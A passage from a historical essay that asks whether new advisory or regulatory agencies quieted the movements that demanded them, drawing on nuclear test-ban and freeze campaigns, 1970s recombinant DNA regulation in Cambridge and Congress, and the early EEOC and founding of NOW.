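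The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), the largest of the new groups, opened its campaign in November 1957 with a full-page newspaper advertisement. Weigel reports that it had 130 chapters and 25,000 members by mid-1958. SANE relied on famous sponsors and access to politicians. Students were impatient with this approach and created their own organisations, including the Student Peace Union in 1959, whose conventions attracted hundreds of delegates over the next few years.

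The campaign had some effect on testing before Congress created any new agency. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union voluntarily stopped testing in late 1958, and the pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed in the autumn of 1961. *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* (Wittner, 2013) quotes President Eisenhower telling weapons scientists that the country could not allow itself to be "crucified on a cross of atoms". Wittner, a historian who gave this account to a disarmament network, credits protest with a great deal, but his evidence here comes from officials' own words.

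### What the agency of 1961 could decide

Kennedy signed the law creating the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in September 1961, within weeks of the new Soviet tests. Its director became the principal adviser on arms control to the president and the secretary of state. The agency could do research, prepare American positions for negotiations, manage those negotiations under the State Department's direction, and inform the public.

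The 1961 agency could not stop a test, cancel a weapon or overrule the Pentagon. The Atomic Energy Commission carried out the tests with the president's authority, and the armed services decided which weapons to request. The law expressly gave the agency no authority to commit the country to disarm or to reduce its forces, which would take a treaty or a further act of Congress. The agency therefore had almost no decision powers, but its staff would help to write any agreement a president wanted, an advantage that bodies without such powers often lack.

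Protest did not fall after the agency opened. Within weeks Women Strike for Peace, a new grassroots group, brought out 50,000 women in sixty cities. In February 1962 a coalition of campus groups took 5,000 students to Washington, where a small delegation discussed testing with Kennedy's national security adviser. According to the theory of symbolic reassurance, the new agency should have made these protesters feel safer. It may have reassured them somewhat, but evidently not enough to outweigh their fears. The tests had started again, Berlin was in crisis and the president was urging families to prepare fallout shelters.

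### The treaty and the silence after it

In November 1962, a month after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy asked SANE's co-chairman, Norman Cousins, to convince the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the president sincerely wanted a treaty. Cousins travelled between the two men and helped to write the speech in which Kennedy announced new talks. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, and the Senate approved it on 24 September.

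Cousins's relationship with Kennedy is the closest the test ban campaign came to the co-optation of a leader. Kennedy gave him access and, after ratification, one of the original signed copies of the treaty. But Cousins did not obviously give up anything SANE wanted. He used the access to help obtain its main demand, and he was still trying to keep SANE focused on nuclear disarmament in 1967, when he resigned over its turn towards the radical wing of the anti-war movement.

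The treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground tests if they did not spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, and it set no limit on how many weapons a country could build or what kind. France and China did not sign. The treaty addressed most of the concern about strontium in milk but did very little directly about the danger of nuclear war, though it suggested that the American and Soviet governments could agree on something.

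Boyer shows how quickly the issue then faded. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem fell from 64 per cent in 1959 to 16 per cent in 1965. The number of magazine articles about nuclear weapons dropped sharply after 1963. The Student Peace Union disbanded after only 25 delegates came to its convention in the spring of 1964.

The polls measure the salience of nuclear war rather than fear of it. They were taken six years apart, and the agency's founding, the missile crisis and the treaty all fell between them, so they cannot show when the change happened. The best evidence for the timing is a contemporary account by Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He wrote in January 1964 that the peace movement had flourished a year earlier and that the public had since turned elsewhere. He attributed this to the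 easing of the conflict over Cuba, the treaty, and vague signs of better relations with Moscow.

Meanwhile the arms race continued. Boyer reports that the United States conducted more nuclear tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. The earlier total is low partly because that period includes nearly three years of the voluntary pause, but the comparison does show that the treaty moved testing underground without reducing it. Both countries also built more warheads and made them more accurate.

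### Boyer's reasons

Boyer first rejects three explanations for the public's silence. He argues that the danger had not really shrunk, because a series of agreements up to 1972 had hardly slowed the growth of the arsenals. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton argued that people numb themselves to a threat too terrible to think about, but Boyer objects that numbness cannot explain why Americans were alarmed in 1960, silent in 1970 and alarmed again in 1982. He makes the same objection to blaming the Pentagon and its contractors, who were influential throughout.

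Boyer's own first reason is that people perceived less risk. Treaties and negotiations "did convey the appearance of progress", whatever their effect on the arsenals. He quotes a disillusioned former adviser to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who complained in 1974 that the superpowers were signing cosmetic agreements about trivial threats. But Boyer adds that people had some reason to relax. The chance of nuclear war depends on how likely governments are to start one as well as on how many weapons they own, and relations between Washington and Moscow had improved.

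The second reason is that the danger became harder to see. Tests no longer dominated the news or polluted the air, the government said less about shelters, and Hiroshima was further in the past. Films and novels about nuclear war became rarer, so people had fewer reminders of it. Boyer also blames the acronyms and comforting names given to the weapons, such as Minuteman and Hound Dog.

The third factor was the promise of nuclear power, and here a government agency did play a direct part. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission for most of the 1960s, tirelessly promoted a future of cheap electricity and medical wonders. In a 1967 speech, he said Americans need not fear their nuclear future, and he did not mention weapons. The scientists had campaigned for the Commission in 1946 partly because they feared military control of the atom, but twenty years later its chairman was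 helping to draw public attention away from nuclear weapons.

Boyer's fourth reason is nuclear strategy, which discouraged people partly because it had become a specialty of experts at research institutes. Outsiders could not follow the experts' arguments and often could not see their data. The experts' conclusion was also reassuring. According to the theory of deterrence, as Defense Secretary Robert McNamara presented it in 1967, the weapons existed so that nobody would use them, and the arms race might level off once each side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

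Finally, the Vietnam War became the peace movement's main concern. In a 1969 poll that asked for the two or three most important problems, 63 per cent mentioned Vietnam and 2 per cent nuclear war. At SANE's board meeting in July 1966, disarmament was ninth on the agenda, below a long list of items about the war, and the board agreed that Vietnam must come first until the war ended. By the time SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name in 1969, its original campaign had almost disappeared.

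Boyer combines the war with the rise of the New Left, the student radicals of the 1960s. Their quarrel with SANE began well before the treaty. In 1960, after a senator charged that communists had infiltrated SANE, its board barred communists from membership and revoked the charter of its New York committee. Several directors resigned and the student branch broke away. Many young campaigners joined Students for a Democratic Society, which wanted to organise the poor and distrusted SANE's advertisements and celebrity sponsors. Its organisers soon found that people in poor neighbourhoods cared more about rubbish collection than about the arms race.

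In its 1963 manifesto, written just after the treaty was announced, the Society cited the agreement as evidence that the Kennedy administration wanted to avoid a general nuclear war. It concluded that the government would manage that danger by itself and that radicals should concentrate on the government's smaller wars and interventions. Boyer calls this "a remarkable gesture of faith" in experts. The manifesto is the best evidence in his article that a partial measure reassured people who were politically active, well informed and hostile to the government. Edelman expected symbols to work mainly on large, unorganised groups with poor information, so the manifesto suggests that he underestimated their effect on informed activists.

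The timing of these causes matters more than Boyer allows. Rabinowitch had noticed the change of mood by January 1964, and the Student Peace Union collapsed that spring, but the major escalation in Vietnam did not come until February 1965. Some campus groups had turned to Vietnam early, including one at the University of Wisconsin in the autumn of 1963, but for most Americans the war better explains why the nuclear issue stayed dormant than why it faded. The same is true of the boom in nuclear power and the publicity for deterrence, which both came later in the decade. The most likely causes of the initial decline are therefore the lower perceived risk, the disappearance of visible tests and the split among the activists. Wittner would add exhaustion after years of campaigning.

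### The agency or the treaty?

Boyer attributes the appearance of progress to treaties and negotiations, not to the agency, which enters his argument only through its former adviser. Several facts support him. Protest grew during the agency's first months and fell after the treaty. The press and the public greeted the treaty with near euphoria, and there is no sign of a similar response to the agency. In Britain, which signed the treaty but had no comparable agency in 1963, the anti-nuclear movement also faded in the mid-1960s.

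The agency and the treaty are still not fully separable. The agency's deputy director, Adrian Fisher, went to Moscow with the American negotiators in 1963 and helped to draft the text. From 1969 its director, Gerard Smith, led the American delegation in the strategic arms talks. The "elaborate staging" of those talks, as one critic quoted by Boyer put it, probably persuaded many people that the threat was diminishing. An agency that cannot decide anything may therefore calm the public indirectly, by helping to produce regular meetings and agreements. That seems plausible for the 1970s, but the agency would have played only a supporting part in the decline in advocacy in 1963 and 1964, since Kennedy could have negotiated the treaty through the State Department, as Eisenhower had negotiated over testing before him.

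The treaty was more than a symbol. It gave people who had joined the campaign because of fallout most of what they wanted, so they had good reason to stop campaigning. Their satisfaction cannot account for all of the decline, because the polls recorded a fall in concern about war rather than about contaminated milk. Some of that fall was a sensible response to better relations with Moscow and some was probably misplaced comfort, but the polls do not show how much was due to each. The treaty clearly separated the people who feared fallout from those who wanted disarmament, as Meyer expects a partial concession to do, and those who wanted disarmament had much less support on their own.

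### The freeze

The silence lasted about fifteen years. By 1980 peace groups were uniting behind the defence analyst Randall Forsberg's proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 between half a million and a million people demonstrated in New York for this nuclear freeze. That autumn voters approved it in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot, and Wittner reports that polls found 70 to 80 per cent support.

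The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had existed throughout, so any reassurance it provided did not last. Wittner attributes the revival to accidents and contamination at nuclear power plants, the end of the Vietnam War, the return of the Cold War and, above all, the Reagan administration's casual talk about nuclear war. SANE and Physicians for Social Responsibility, which had survived the quiet years in reduced form, also contributed, and they grew rapidly once the public was alarmed again. The revival also fits Meyer's view that middle-class peace movements mobilise mostly when government shuts them out. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement negotiated by earlier presidents, and he filled senior posts with people who shared his opinion, including Kenneth Adelman, who became director of the arms control agency.

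In *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), Meyer attributes this campaign's decline mainly to its success in attracting politicians. The freeze was simple enough for a town meeting to vote on, which made it attractive to members of Congress who wanted to oppose Reagan without proposing a detailed policy. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in March 1982. Established arms control groups in Washington also took up the cause, although many cared less about a complete halt than about restarting negotiations between the two governments. The demand became vaguer as the coalition widened.

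In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution that amendments had weakened. Later that month it voted to fund the MX, a new long-range missile, with the help of some members who had supported the freeze. Reagan meanwhile moderated his language and pursued talks, which made it harder to present him as a reckless man whom only mass protest could restrain. Many activists put their energy into the 1984 elections. The Democratic platform included the freeze, but Reagan carried 49 states. The national organisations survived with professional staff and Washington offices, and the Freeze Campaign merged with SANE in 1987, but by then the movement had lost its crowds and most of its press coverage.

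All of this happened without a new agency. Politicians adopted the campaign's slogan but not most of its content, and its organisers moved more or less voluntarily from protest to lobbying and elections. The institutions absorbed a diluted version of the demand more than they absorbed the leaders. Agencies in particular are therefore harder to blame for demobilisation, since Congress and an election had much the same effect within about three years.

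Wittner is more positive about what the protests achieved. He points out that Congress paid for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles planned, and he argues that Reagan's "zero option" of 1981 was an attempt to dampen protest in Europe. Under that proposal, the United States would cancel its new medium-range missiles there if the Soviet Union removed its own. Some Western officials supported the offer because they expected Moscow to refuse. When Mikhail Gorbachev eventually accepted it, withdrawing it was politically impossible. The treaty that he and Reagan signed in December 1987 eliminated the missiles.

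## Genetic engineering: the advisory committee of 1974 and the law that was not passed

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked for a committee to advise on which of their own experiments were too dangerous. The atomic scientists had asked for more, an agency that would take control of their field away from the army. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that paid for most American biomedical research, set up the biologists' committee the same year. Most of the citizens who distrusted the research organised later, and they wanted a law that covered companies as well as universities, local power to refuse a laboratory, or a halt to the work. They never got the law. The group that eventually went quiet was not the one that had asked for the committee, so the case tests the claim only indirectly.

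### Why people were afraid

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism with an enzyme and joining it to DNA from another. They usually put the combined DNA into a bacterium, which copies the foreign genes whenever it divides.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the hybrid into *Escherichia coli*, the usual bacterium for such work, which lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object that Berg would be putting a tumour virus into a germ that grows in people. Berg postponed the experiment. Donald Fredrickson tells this story in detail in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). He became director of NIH in 1975 and made many of the decisions described below, so his accounts are well informed but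 not neutral.

Other people feared what the technique might lead to. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, the public often saw the research as a step towards engineering human beings, although the researchers had quite different aims. Sealing laboratories to contain germs did not address that fear.

### The committee, the conference and the guidelines

In July 1974 Berg and a small group of colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to other DNA. The group also asked the director of NIH to appoint a committee to assess the hazards and draft guidelines. This became the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which could recommend rules to the director but not impose any. Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, complained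 that most of the committee's members already used recombinant DNA techniques or planned to. Park and Thacher both belonged to Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists that had grown out of the protests against the Vietnam War.

About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. Berg chose the final guest list. Science for the People sent an open letter arguing that biologists could not regulate the field wisely alone, and the participants received copies but never formally discussed it. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told them that the public would insist on a say and described how injured people might sue. By Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter among themselves. The next morning they agreed to go ahead with safeguards, and only four or five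 voted against the final statement. The NIH committee met for the first time a day later and adopted the statement as interim rules.

NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They ranked experiments by supposed danger and matched each class to one of four levels of laboratory containment, P1 to P4. For the riskier work, scientists also had to use strains that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. NIH could withhold grants from anyone who broke the rules, and other federal agencies soon applied the same rules to the research they funded. The guidelines did not bind drug companies that paid for their own research.

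Fredrickson explains in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he held a public hearing on the draft guidelines because it was the only way "to decompress rising tensions". He also issued the guidelines before NIH had prepared the environmental study that federal law might require, partly because critics in several towns were threatening to win local rules or bans if no federal standard appeared. He therefore intended something close to the calming effect that Edelman attributed to official acts, though he also thought the guidelines would make the research safer.

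At first the public became more alarmed. Time's 1977 article *Doomsday* reported that Asilomar had increased public fear, because newspapers that had paid little attention to the subject began printing scare headlines. The largest public disputes began a year or more after the committee's first meeting.

### A citizens' board in Cambridge

Early in 1976, more than 600 people attended a two-day forum on the research at the University of Michigan, and the university's faculty committees then approved the work almost unanimously. Scientists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, met more opposition. In June a local newspaper reported that Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory and that some of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had been picking fights with the university for years. Hundreds of people came to the city council's hearings.

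Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that Vellucci helped turn a question of national research policy into one of urban public health. Vellucci asked whether the research belonged in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. This change mattered legally because Massachusetts towns could prohibit anything they judged injurious to public health, whoever funded it.

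The council imposed a moratorium and appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. The moratorium lasted three months according to Scheffler and six according to Park and Thacher. The board's members included a nurse, a social worker, two physicians, a businessman and a homemaker, and none had a professional interest in the research. They heard 75 hours of testimony over more than four months. In January 1977 they recommended that the work resume under stricter rules than NIH's, with monitoring for escaped organisms and health checks on laboratory workers. In February the council passed an ordinance that followed their advice, banned P4 work, and set up a city committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees.

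People disagreed about how much the critics had won. Time judged the new standards only slightly stricter than NIH's, but the MIT virologist David Baltimore complained that the city forbade experiments that NIH allowed. Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University scholar who sat on the board, described its report as a statement against elitism and self-regulation in science. The board wrote that such decisions must not be made "within the inner circles of the scientific establishment", but it also placed the ethical and philosophical questions outside its charge.

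### The bills of 1977 and 1978

National groups wanted Congress to act. The environmental group Friends of the Earth coordinated a petition that grew into the Coalition for Responsible Genetic Research, which had over 500 individual and group members by March 1977. The Coalition called for a moratorium until the public had debated the research, and the Sierra Club helped pay for its lobbyist in Washington.

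Fredrickson counted 12 bills to regulate the research in the 1977–78 Congress. Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the administration's bill in April 1977 and then rewrote it. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a magazine article hostile to the proposal, describes a federal commission that would license and inspect laboratories and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation. The commission was to be independent of NIH, which both funded and regulated the research. Kennedy would also have let cities and states adopt stricter rules. Representative Paul Rogers of Florida proposed leaving regulatory power with the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, NIH's parent. Park and Thacher objected that the department would have the same conflict of interest as the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear technology.

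Many scientists and drug companies supported a federal law at first, because it could override rules set by cities such as Cambridge. The Harvard Crimson reported that Harvard lobbied for an override clause and withdrew its support for Rogers's bill when an amendment softened the wording. Representative Harley Staggers then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new bill. Citizens' groups also wanted a federal law, but only as a national minimum, whereas universities wanted it to stop towns from adding stricter rules.

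Scientists soon turned against strict legislation. NIH contributed to this by inviting scientific leaders in February 1977 to read passages from the proposed laws, including the heavy penalties. Fredrickson recalls that their remaining indifference disappeared two weeks later, at an angry public forum. In June most of the molecular biologists at a research conference declared that they and others had exaggerated the hazards. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, found it ironic that some of those who had first raised the alarm were now working hard against the strictest parts of Kennedy's bill. Kennedy gave up on the bill that autumn. A milder bill, which would have applied the guidelines to everyone for two years while a commission studied the question, also failed. None of the 12 bills became law.

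NIH then relaxed the guidelines. The new rules, which took effect on 2 January 1979, exempted many experiments, required less security for others, and allowed for further revision and even eventual abolition. The health secretary took over appointments to the advisory committee and brought in more non-scientists. Krimsky joined it but continued to write critically about the research, so his appointment does not seem to have co-opted him. By the early 1980s few of the original controls remained. The critics had gained what Gamson called acceptance just as policy was moving away from what they wanted.

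### How an expert committee can narrow a dispute

One explanation for the campaign's decline is that the committee shifted the debate to technical questions that most of the critics could not help answer. A citizen at a town meeting can ask whether anybody should be altering genes for profit, and has as much right to an opinion on that as a Nobel laureate. An expert committee instead asks how likely a particular strain of bacterium is to escape and cause disease. If the experts later decide that the risk is small, they can relax the rules and treat the matter as settled, although nobody has answered the citizen's question.

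*The recombinant DNA case* reports that vocal members of the public made this objection at the time, accusing the experts of reducing the dispute to a technical issue. The historian Susan Wright, who had raised the subject at Michigan in 1976, argues in *Molecular Politics* that the narrowing began at Asilomar, where the organisers assumed that the questions were technical and that biomedical researchers should play the central part in answering them. Botelho (2019), in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era*, notes that scholars have long criticised the conference as insular.

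This explanation fits 1974 and 1975 well but not 1976 and 1977, when the dispute moved out of the expert committee and into city councils, courts and Congress. Some critics also had plenty of scientific standing. Ruth Hubbard was a Harvard biologist, and Jonathan Beckwith, who signed the letter to Asilomar, had led the first team to isolate a gene. The Cambridge board showed that people without scientific training could question experts for months and reach their own decision. The city had told the board to consider only public health, so its inquiry was nearly as narrow as the NIH committee's.

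The explanation works better for 1978, though in a different form. By then, Fredrickson writes, opponents were concentrating on the procedure for changing and administering the rules. NIH and its parent department published their proposals, held hearings in December 1977 and September 1978, and received 170 letters. Officials also met separately with a group of environmentalists. Fredrickson thought this left even "the most fervent dissident" with no grounds to complain about a lack of consultation. The critics had spent much of the year arguing about how NIH should consult the public, and by the end of it the rules were looser. However, the bills in Congress had been losing support since 1977, before most of this consultation, so the hearings cannot be the main reason the bills failed.

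The committee may have weakened the case for a law more directly, because Congress could rely on the guidelines instead. In July 1976, a month after NIH issued them, Kennedy and Senator Jacob Javits asked President Ford to extend them to all federal and private research. The guidelines thus gave campaigners for a law something definite to demand at first, but two years later they had become a substitute for one. When the revised version came out, the health secretary asked agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration to apply it to companies under their existing powers, and Fredrickson wrote that there was no immediate need to revive the attempt to pass a law.

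### New evidence, lobbying and commercial hopes

Participants who think the outcome was right have a simpler explanation, that the danger turned out to be small. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what was known about *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, and dismissed the idea that it could easily become an epidemic germ. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists had not consulted experts on infection earlier. Maxine Singer, a biochemist who had taken the risk seriously enough to help organise Asilomar, had pointed out in *Testimony/California State Legislature* (Singer 1977) that scientists were taking all these precautions although nobody had shown that the experiments could produce a hazardous organism.

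Krimsky objected in 1977 that many claims of safety relied on analogy, theory and a narrow base of data. Some members of the Cambridge board doubted that results from tests under ideal conditions would hold in ordinary laboratories. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, attributes the fall of the controls to social interests rather than to a technical answer. She argues that considerable scientific uncertainty remained, so the evidence was compatible with more than one policy. That is a reasonable point, but it does not make the new evidence unimportant. The Falmouth review addressed the fear that had made the headlines, and a senator who read it could sensibly have lost interest in a licensing commission.

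Lobbying explains the failure of the bills most directly. Fredrickson says that legislators' enthusiasm cooled after scientists and their organisations made strong appeals to Congress. Lobbyists did not appeal to ordinary citizens in the same way, but the scientists' change of mind probably affected them too. Park and Thacher thought the Cambridge board could be as critical as it was partly because a minority of local scientists opposed the research. The public campaign had started from the scientists' own warning, and when most molecular biologists withdrew it, the campaign lost much of its authority. This would probably have happened even without an advisory committee.

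Commercial hopes rose during the same years, as researchers put the rat insulin gene into bacteria. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, credits an earlier cloning experiment by John Morrow, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer with a crucial role in changing how scientists and the public felt about the technique.

Wright's comparison with Britain helps to separate these causes. Trade unionists represented laboratory workers on Britain's own advisory group, and from 1976 to 1978 British policy differed from American policy. After 1978 the British government also began to worry about foreign competition, the union representatives dropped their reservations, and the two countries' policies became similar again. If critics had mainly needed seats on the committee, Britain should have kept its stricter controls for longer. The comparison suggests that competition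 for a new industry mattered more than who sat on the committee.

### What came back

Biotechnology companies began looking for premises around Boston in 1980. Where they chose a neighbourhood without local rules, people turned out much as they had in 1976.

| Meeting | Local rules at the time | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, summer 1976 | None | Hundreds | Park and Thacher |
| Somerville, January 1981 | None | 200 | Scheffler |
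| Mission Hill, Boston, 1981 | None | Hundreds | Scheffler |
| Cambridge, May 1982 | Ordinance of 1981 | Nobody came to object | Scheffler |

The contrast between Cambridge and Mission Hill is some evidence that regulation reassures residents. In 1980, when Biogen first applied to work in Cambridge, the city's committee was barely functioning and a later ordinance had accidentally repealed the rules. A former member of the review board told a hearing that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened". The council passed a revised ordinance in April 1981, and a year later no citizens appeared when Biogen asked to build a manufacturing plant. But the city could refuse a permit, so the case does not show whether a purely advisory body would have the same effect. The contrast may also have arisen because Cambridge wanted the jobs and taxes, which had won over even Vellucci by 1982, and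 because Mission Hill's residents were unusually well organised after years of opposing a hospital power station.

Towns around Boston continued to pass such rules and had about ninety by 2024. Scheffler shows that safety campaigners were not behind most of the later ones. Companies had found that settled rules reassured lenders and made sudden local opposition less likely, and their trade association offered towns a model ordinance based on Cambridge's. The activists had meanwhile turned to cloning, human genetic manipulation and genetic screening, and were largely absent when Cambridge was deciding whether to host the industry. Counting local laws would therefore suggest that the movement was growing, even though most of it had left this issue.

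Opponents also went to court. In May 1977 Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant research, and another plaintiff tried to block an NIH experiment to measure the risks of that research. In March 1978 a federal court refused to stop the experiment. In the mid-1980s the highest court in Massachusetts strengthened the towns' position in a case about toxic chemicals, ruling that they could impose health rules stricter than federal law and did not have to give reasons.

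The best-known suit concerned a field test. In 1983 NIH, on its committee's advice, approved a University of California plan to treat potato plants with bacteria altered to protect them from frost. Jeremy Rifkin, who had led protests against genetic engineering in 1977, sued through his Foundation on Economic Trends. A federal judge stopped the test in 1984. An appeal court agreed the following year that NIH had not properly examined the environmental effects, though it let the agency go on considering other releases. The test did not take place until 1987. Rifkin could sue because environmental law applied to decisions by federal agencies, and NIH's approval was a decision he could challenge.

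## Job discrimination: the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission of 1965

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in hiring, firing, pay and promotion, and created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The Commission could investigate a complaint and try to settle it, but it could neither issue orders nor sue an employer. If settlement failed, the worker could sue. After the Commission opened in July 1965, complaints and lawsuits multiplied, women founded a national organisation to protest its inaction, and Congress eventually strengthened it. The case is therefore evidence against the claim that creating a regulator demobilises the advocates who demanded it, although the great civil rights marches faded during the same years.

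### A march traded for a committee

An earlier episode fits the claim much better. In 1941 the union leader A. Philip Randolph threatened to bring 100,000 Black Americans to Washington to protest against their exclusion from defence jobs. Less than a week before the march, President Franklin Roosevelt banned discrimination in defence work and set up a five-man Fair Employment Practice Committee, and Randolph called it off. The EEOC's *Administrative History* (1968) calls the committee ineffectual and notes that it had no enforcement powers. It stopped work early in 1943. Its replacement had a wider remit but no better powers, and expired in 1946.

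Creating the committee stopped one march, but the campaign continued. Randolph's supporters held mass rallies in 1942, and the EEOC counts more than 200 fair employment proposals in Congress between 1941 and 1963. In August 1963 about 250,000 people joined the March on Washington for Jobs and Freedom, which demanded a federal law against job discrimination. By then campaigners had seen several committees without enforcement powers fail, which may explain why they criticised the next one, the EEOC, so quickly.

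### The bargain of 1964

Engstrom (2011) points out in *The Lost Origins of Fair Employment Law* that roughly two dozen states had already passed fully enforceable laws against job discrimination. Many of their commissions could order an employer to stop discriminating, and civil rights groups wanted a federal commission with similar power. Early in 1964, however, an examiner for the Illinois commission ordered Motorola to stop giving job applicants a general ability test. Opponents in Congress used the order as a warning of what a federal commission might do.

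The federal commission lost its powers in two stages. The House settled on a body that could sue but could not issue orders, and workers could sue too. In the Senate, the bill's supporters needed Republican votes to stop southern opponents from filibustering (talking to prevent a vote). They negotiated a substitute bill with the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, which took away the Commission's right to sue as well. Only the Justice Department could now sue over a general pattern of discrimination. Conservative Republicans preferred private lawsuits to a new bureaucracy, so workers kept the right to sue and could recover lawyers' fees if they won.

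A complaint then went through these steps:

1. The worker filed a charge. If the state had its own enforcement agency, that agency usually had 60 days to deal with it first.
2. The Commission investigated and decided whether there was reasonable cause to believe that the employer had broken the law.
3. If there was, it tried to persuade the employer to settle, for which the law allowed at most 60 days.
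4. If persuasion failed, it told the worker, who then had 30 days to sue.
5. The judge could appoint a lawyer for the worker and order the employer to rehire the worker and pay lost wages.

In July 1966 the Commission found reasonable cause to believe that the Seaboard railroad had broken the law by dismissing a man named Johnson. Three weeks later it told him in a letter, quoted in the court opinion on Justia, that its workload had made conciliation impossible but that he could sue within 30 days. He did, and in 1968 an appeal court ruled that the Commission's failure to attempt a settlement did not block his case.

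### The first complaints

The Commission opened with about 100 staff, most of them on loan from other agencies, and nearly 1,000 complaints already waiting. According to the EEOC's *A "Toothless Tiger" Helps Shape the Law and Educate the Public*, most of these complaints had come through the Legal Defense Fund, an independent group of civil rights lawyers that had begun as part of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). Officials had expected 2,000 complaints in the first year and received 8,852. Complaints rose to 12,927 in the second year and 17,272 in the fourth.

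At least a third of the complaints the Commission received in its first year resulted from the NAACP's efforts. In the summer of 1965 NAACP members explained the new law in churches, barbershops and branch meetings, and wrote their own complaint forms before the Commission had any. Jack Greenberg, who directed the Legal Defense Fund, thought the Commission was weak and probably unworkable. He wanted to flood it with cases because he believed the best way to get the law amended was "to show that it doesn't work".

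The NAACP also influenced how the Commission handled complaints. In March 1966 one of its lawyers, Chester Lewis, learned that workers might have to take their grievances to the employer before the Commission would act. He compared this to letting a robber investigate his own robbery and threatened to withdraw all his clients' cases. The Commission did not adopt the requirement. The lawyers who drafted the Commission's rules had advised it to let organisations file complaints in their own name. It refused at first but later agreed.

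Complaint figures somewhat overstate the growth in activism. In 1965 the law covered only firms with at least 100 workers. That threshold fell by 25 workers a year until it reached 25 in 1968, so more people could complain each year. But widening coverage can't explain why the first year's total was more than four times what officials had predicted, since they knew which firms the law covered.

By the middle of 1969, the Commission had received about 54,000 complaints and investigated about 20,000 of them. In its first three years, it took an average of 16 months to process a complaint.

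### The founding of the National Organization for Women

Howard Smith, a Virginia congressman who opposed the civil rights bill, proposed the amendment that added sex to Title VII. The political scientist Jo Freeman reports in *How "Sex" Got Into Title VII* that the Commission regarded the provision as a "fluke" and tried to ignore it. Yet a third of the complaints in the first year alleged sex discrimination. Some came from flight attendants, whose airlines made them leave if they married, became pregnant or reached their early thirties.

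Newspapers printed separate job columns for men and women, and in September 1965 the Commission decided that this was legal. Two of the five commissioners, Aileen Hernandez and Richard Graham, had fought for stricter enforcement, but the other three outvoted them, according to NOW (2014), the organisation that women founded the following year. A month later the chairman, Franklin D. Roosevelt Jr., defended the policy at a conference and said that enforcement for women had to proceed "gradually". *Part I*, the Feminist Majority Foundation's history of the movement, says that the lawyer Pauli Murray told the same conference that the policy violated Title VII. Betty Friedan, whose *The Feminine Mystique* (1963) had made her the best-known feminist in the country, contacted Murray immediately.

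In April 1966 the Commission reaffirmed its approval of the separate columns. That June, delegates from the state commissions on the status of women met in Washington. The organisers told them they had no authority to pass resolutions, but 80 delegates in one workshop voted anyway to demand that President Johnson reappoint Graham, whose term was about to expire. Friedan gathered frustrated participants in her hotel room. Over lunch the next day, EBSCO recounts, 28 women contributed five dollars each and founded the National Organization for Women (NOW). They also sent every commissioner a telegram asking for an end to the separate columns. Ms. Magazine's *Today in Feminist History* lists the Commission's failure to enforce the ban on sex bias among the group's immediate concerns.

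By October NOW had 300 members. In August 1967 it picketed The New York Times over its job columns, and in 1968 the Commission reversed itself and ruled the columns illegal. In 1973 the Supreme Court upheld a Pittsburgh law that banned them.

Two of the Commission's members had meanwhile joined its critics. Graham helped found NOW, and Hernandez left the Commission in 1966 and later became NOW's president. This was the reverse of co-optation, since people left the agency to lead a movement.

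Freeman concludes that the Commission's apathy stimulated the founding of NOW. The order of events supports her, but apathy alone was not enough. The women who met in June 1966 shared a grievance against the Commission, and they already knew one another through the state commissions, most of which dated from the early 1960s and could only study and advise. Friedan's book and the growing number of women in paid work had also made a movement more likely. The younger women's liberation groups that appeared from 1967 grew mainly out of the civil rights movement and the New Left. A women's movement might well have formed without the Commission, though probably later and with a different first target.

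NOW's growth shows that an agency can create a new constituency, but it doesn't show that an agency keeps the old one active. NOW was not the campaign that had demanded the agency, and only a few women's groups had lobbied for the sex provision. The NAACP's complaints and the Legal Defense Fund's lawsuits are better evidence of what happened to the old campaign.

### The strength of a weak agency

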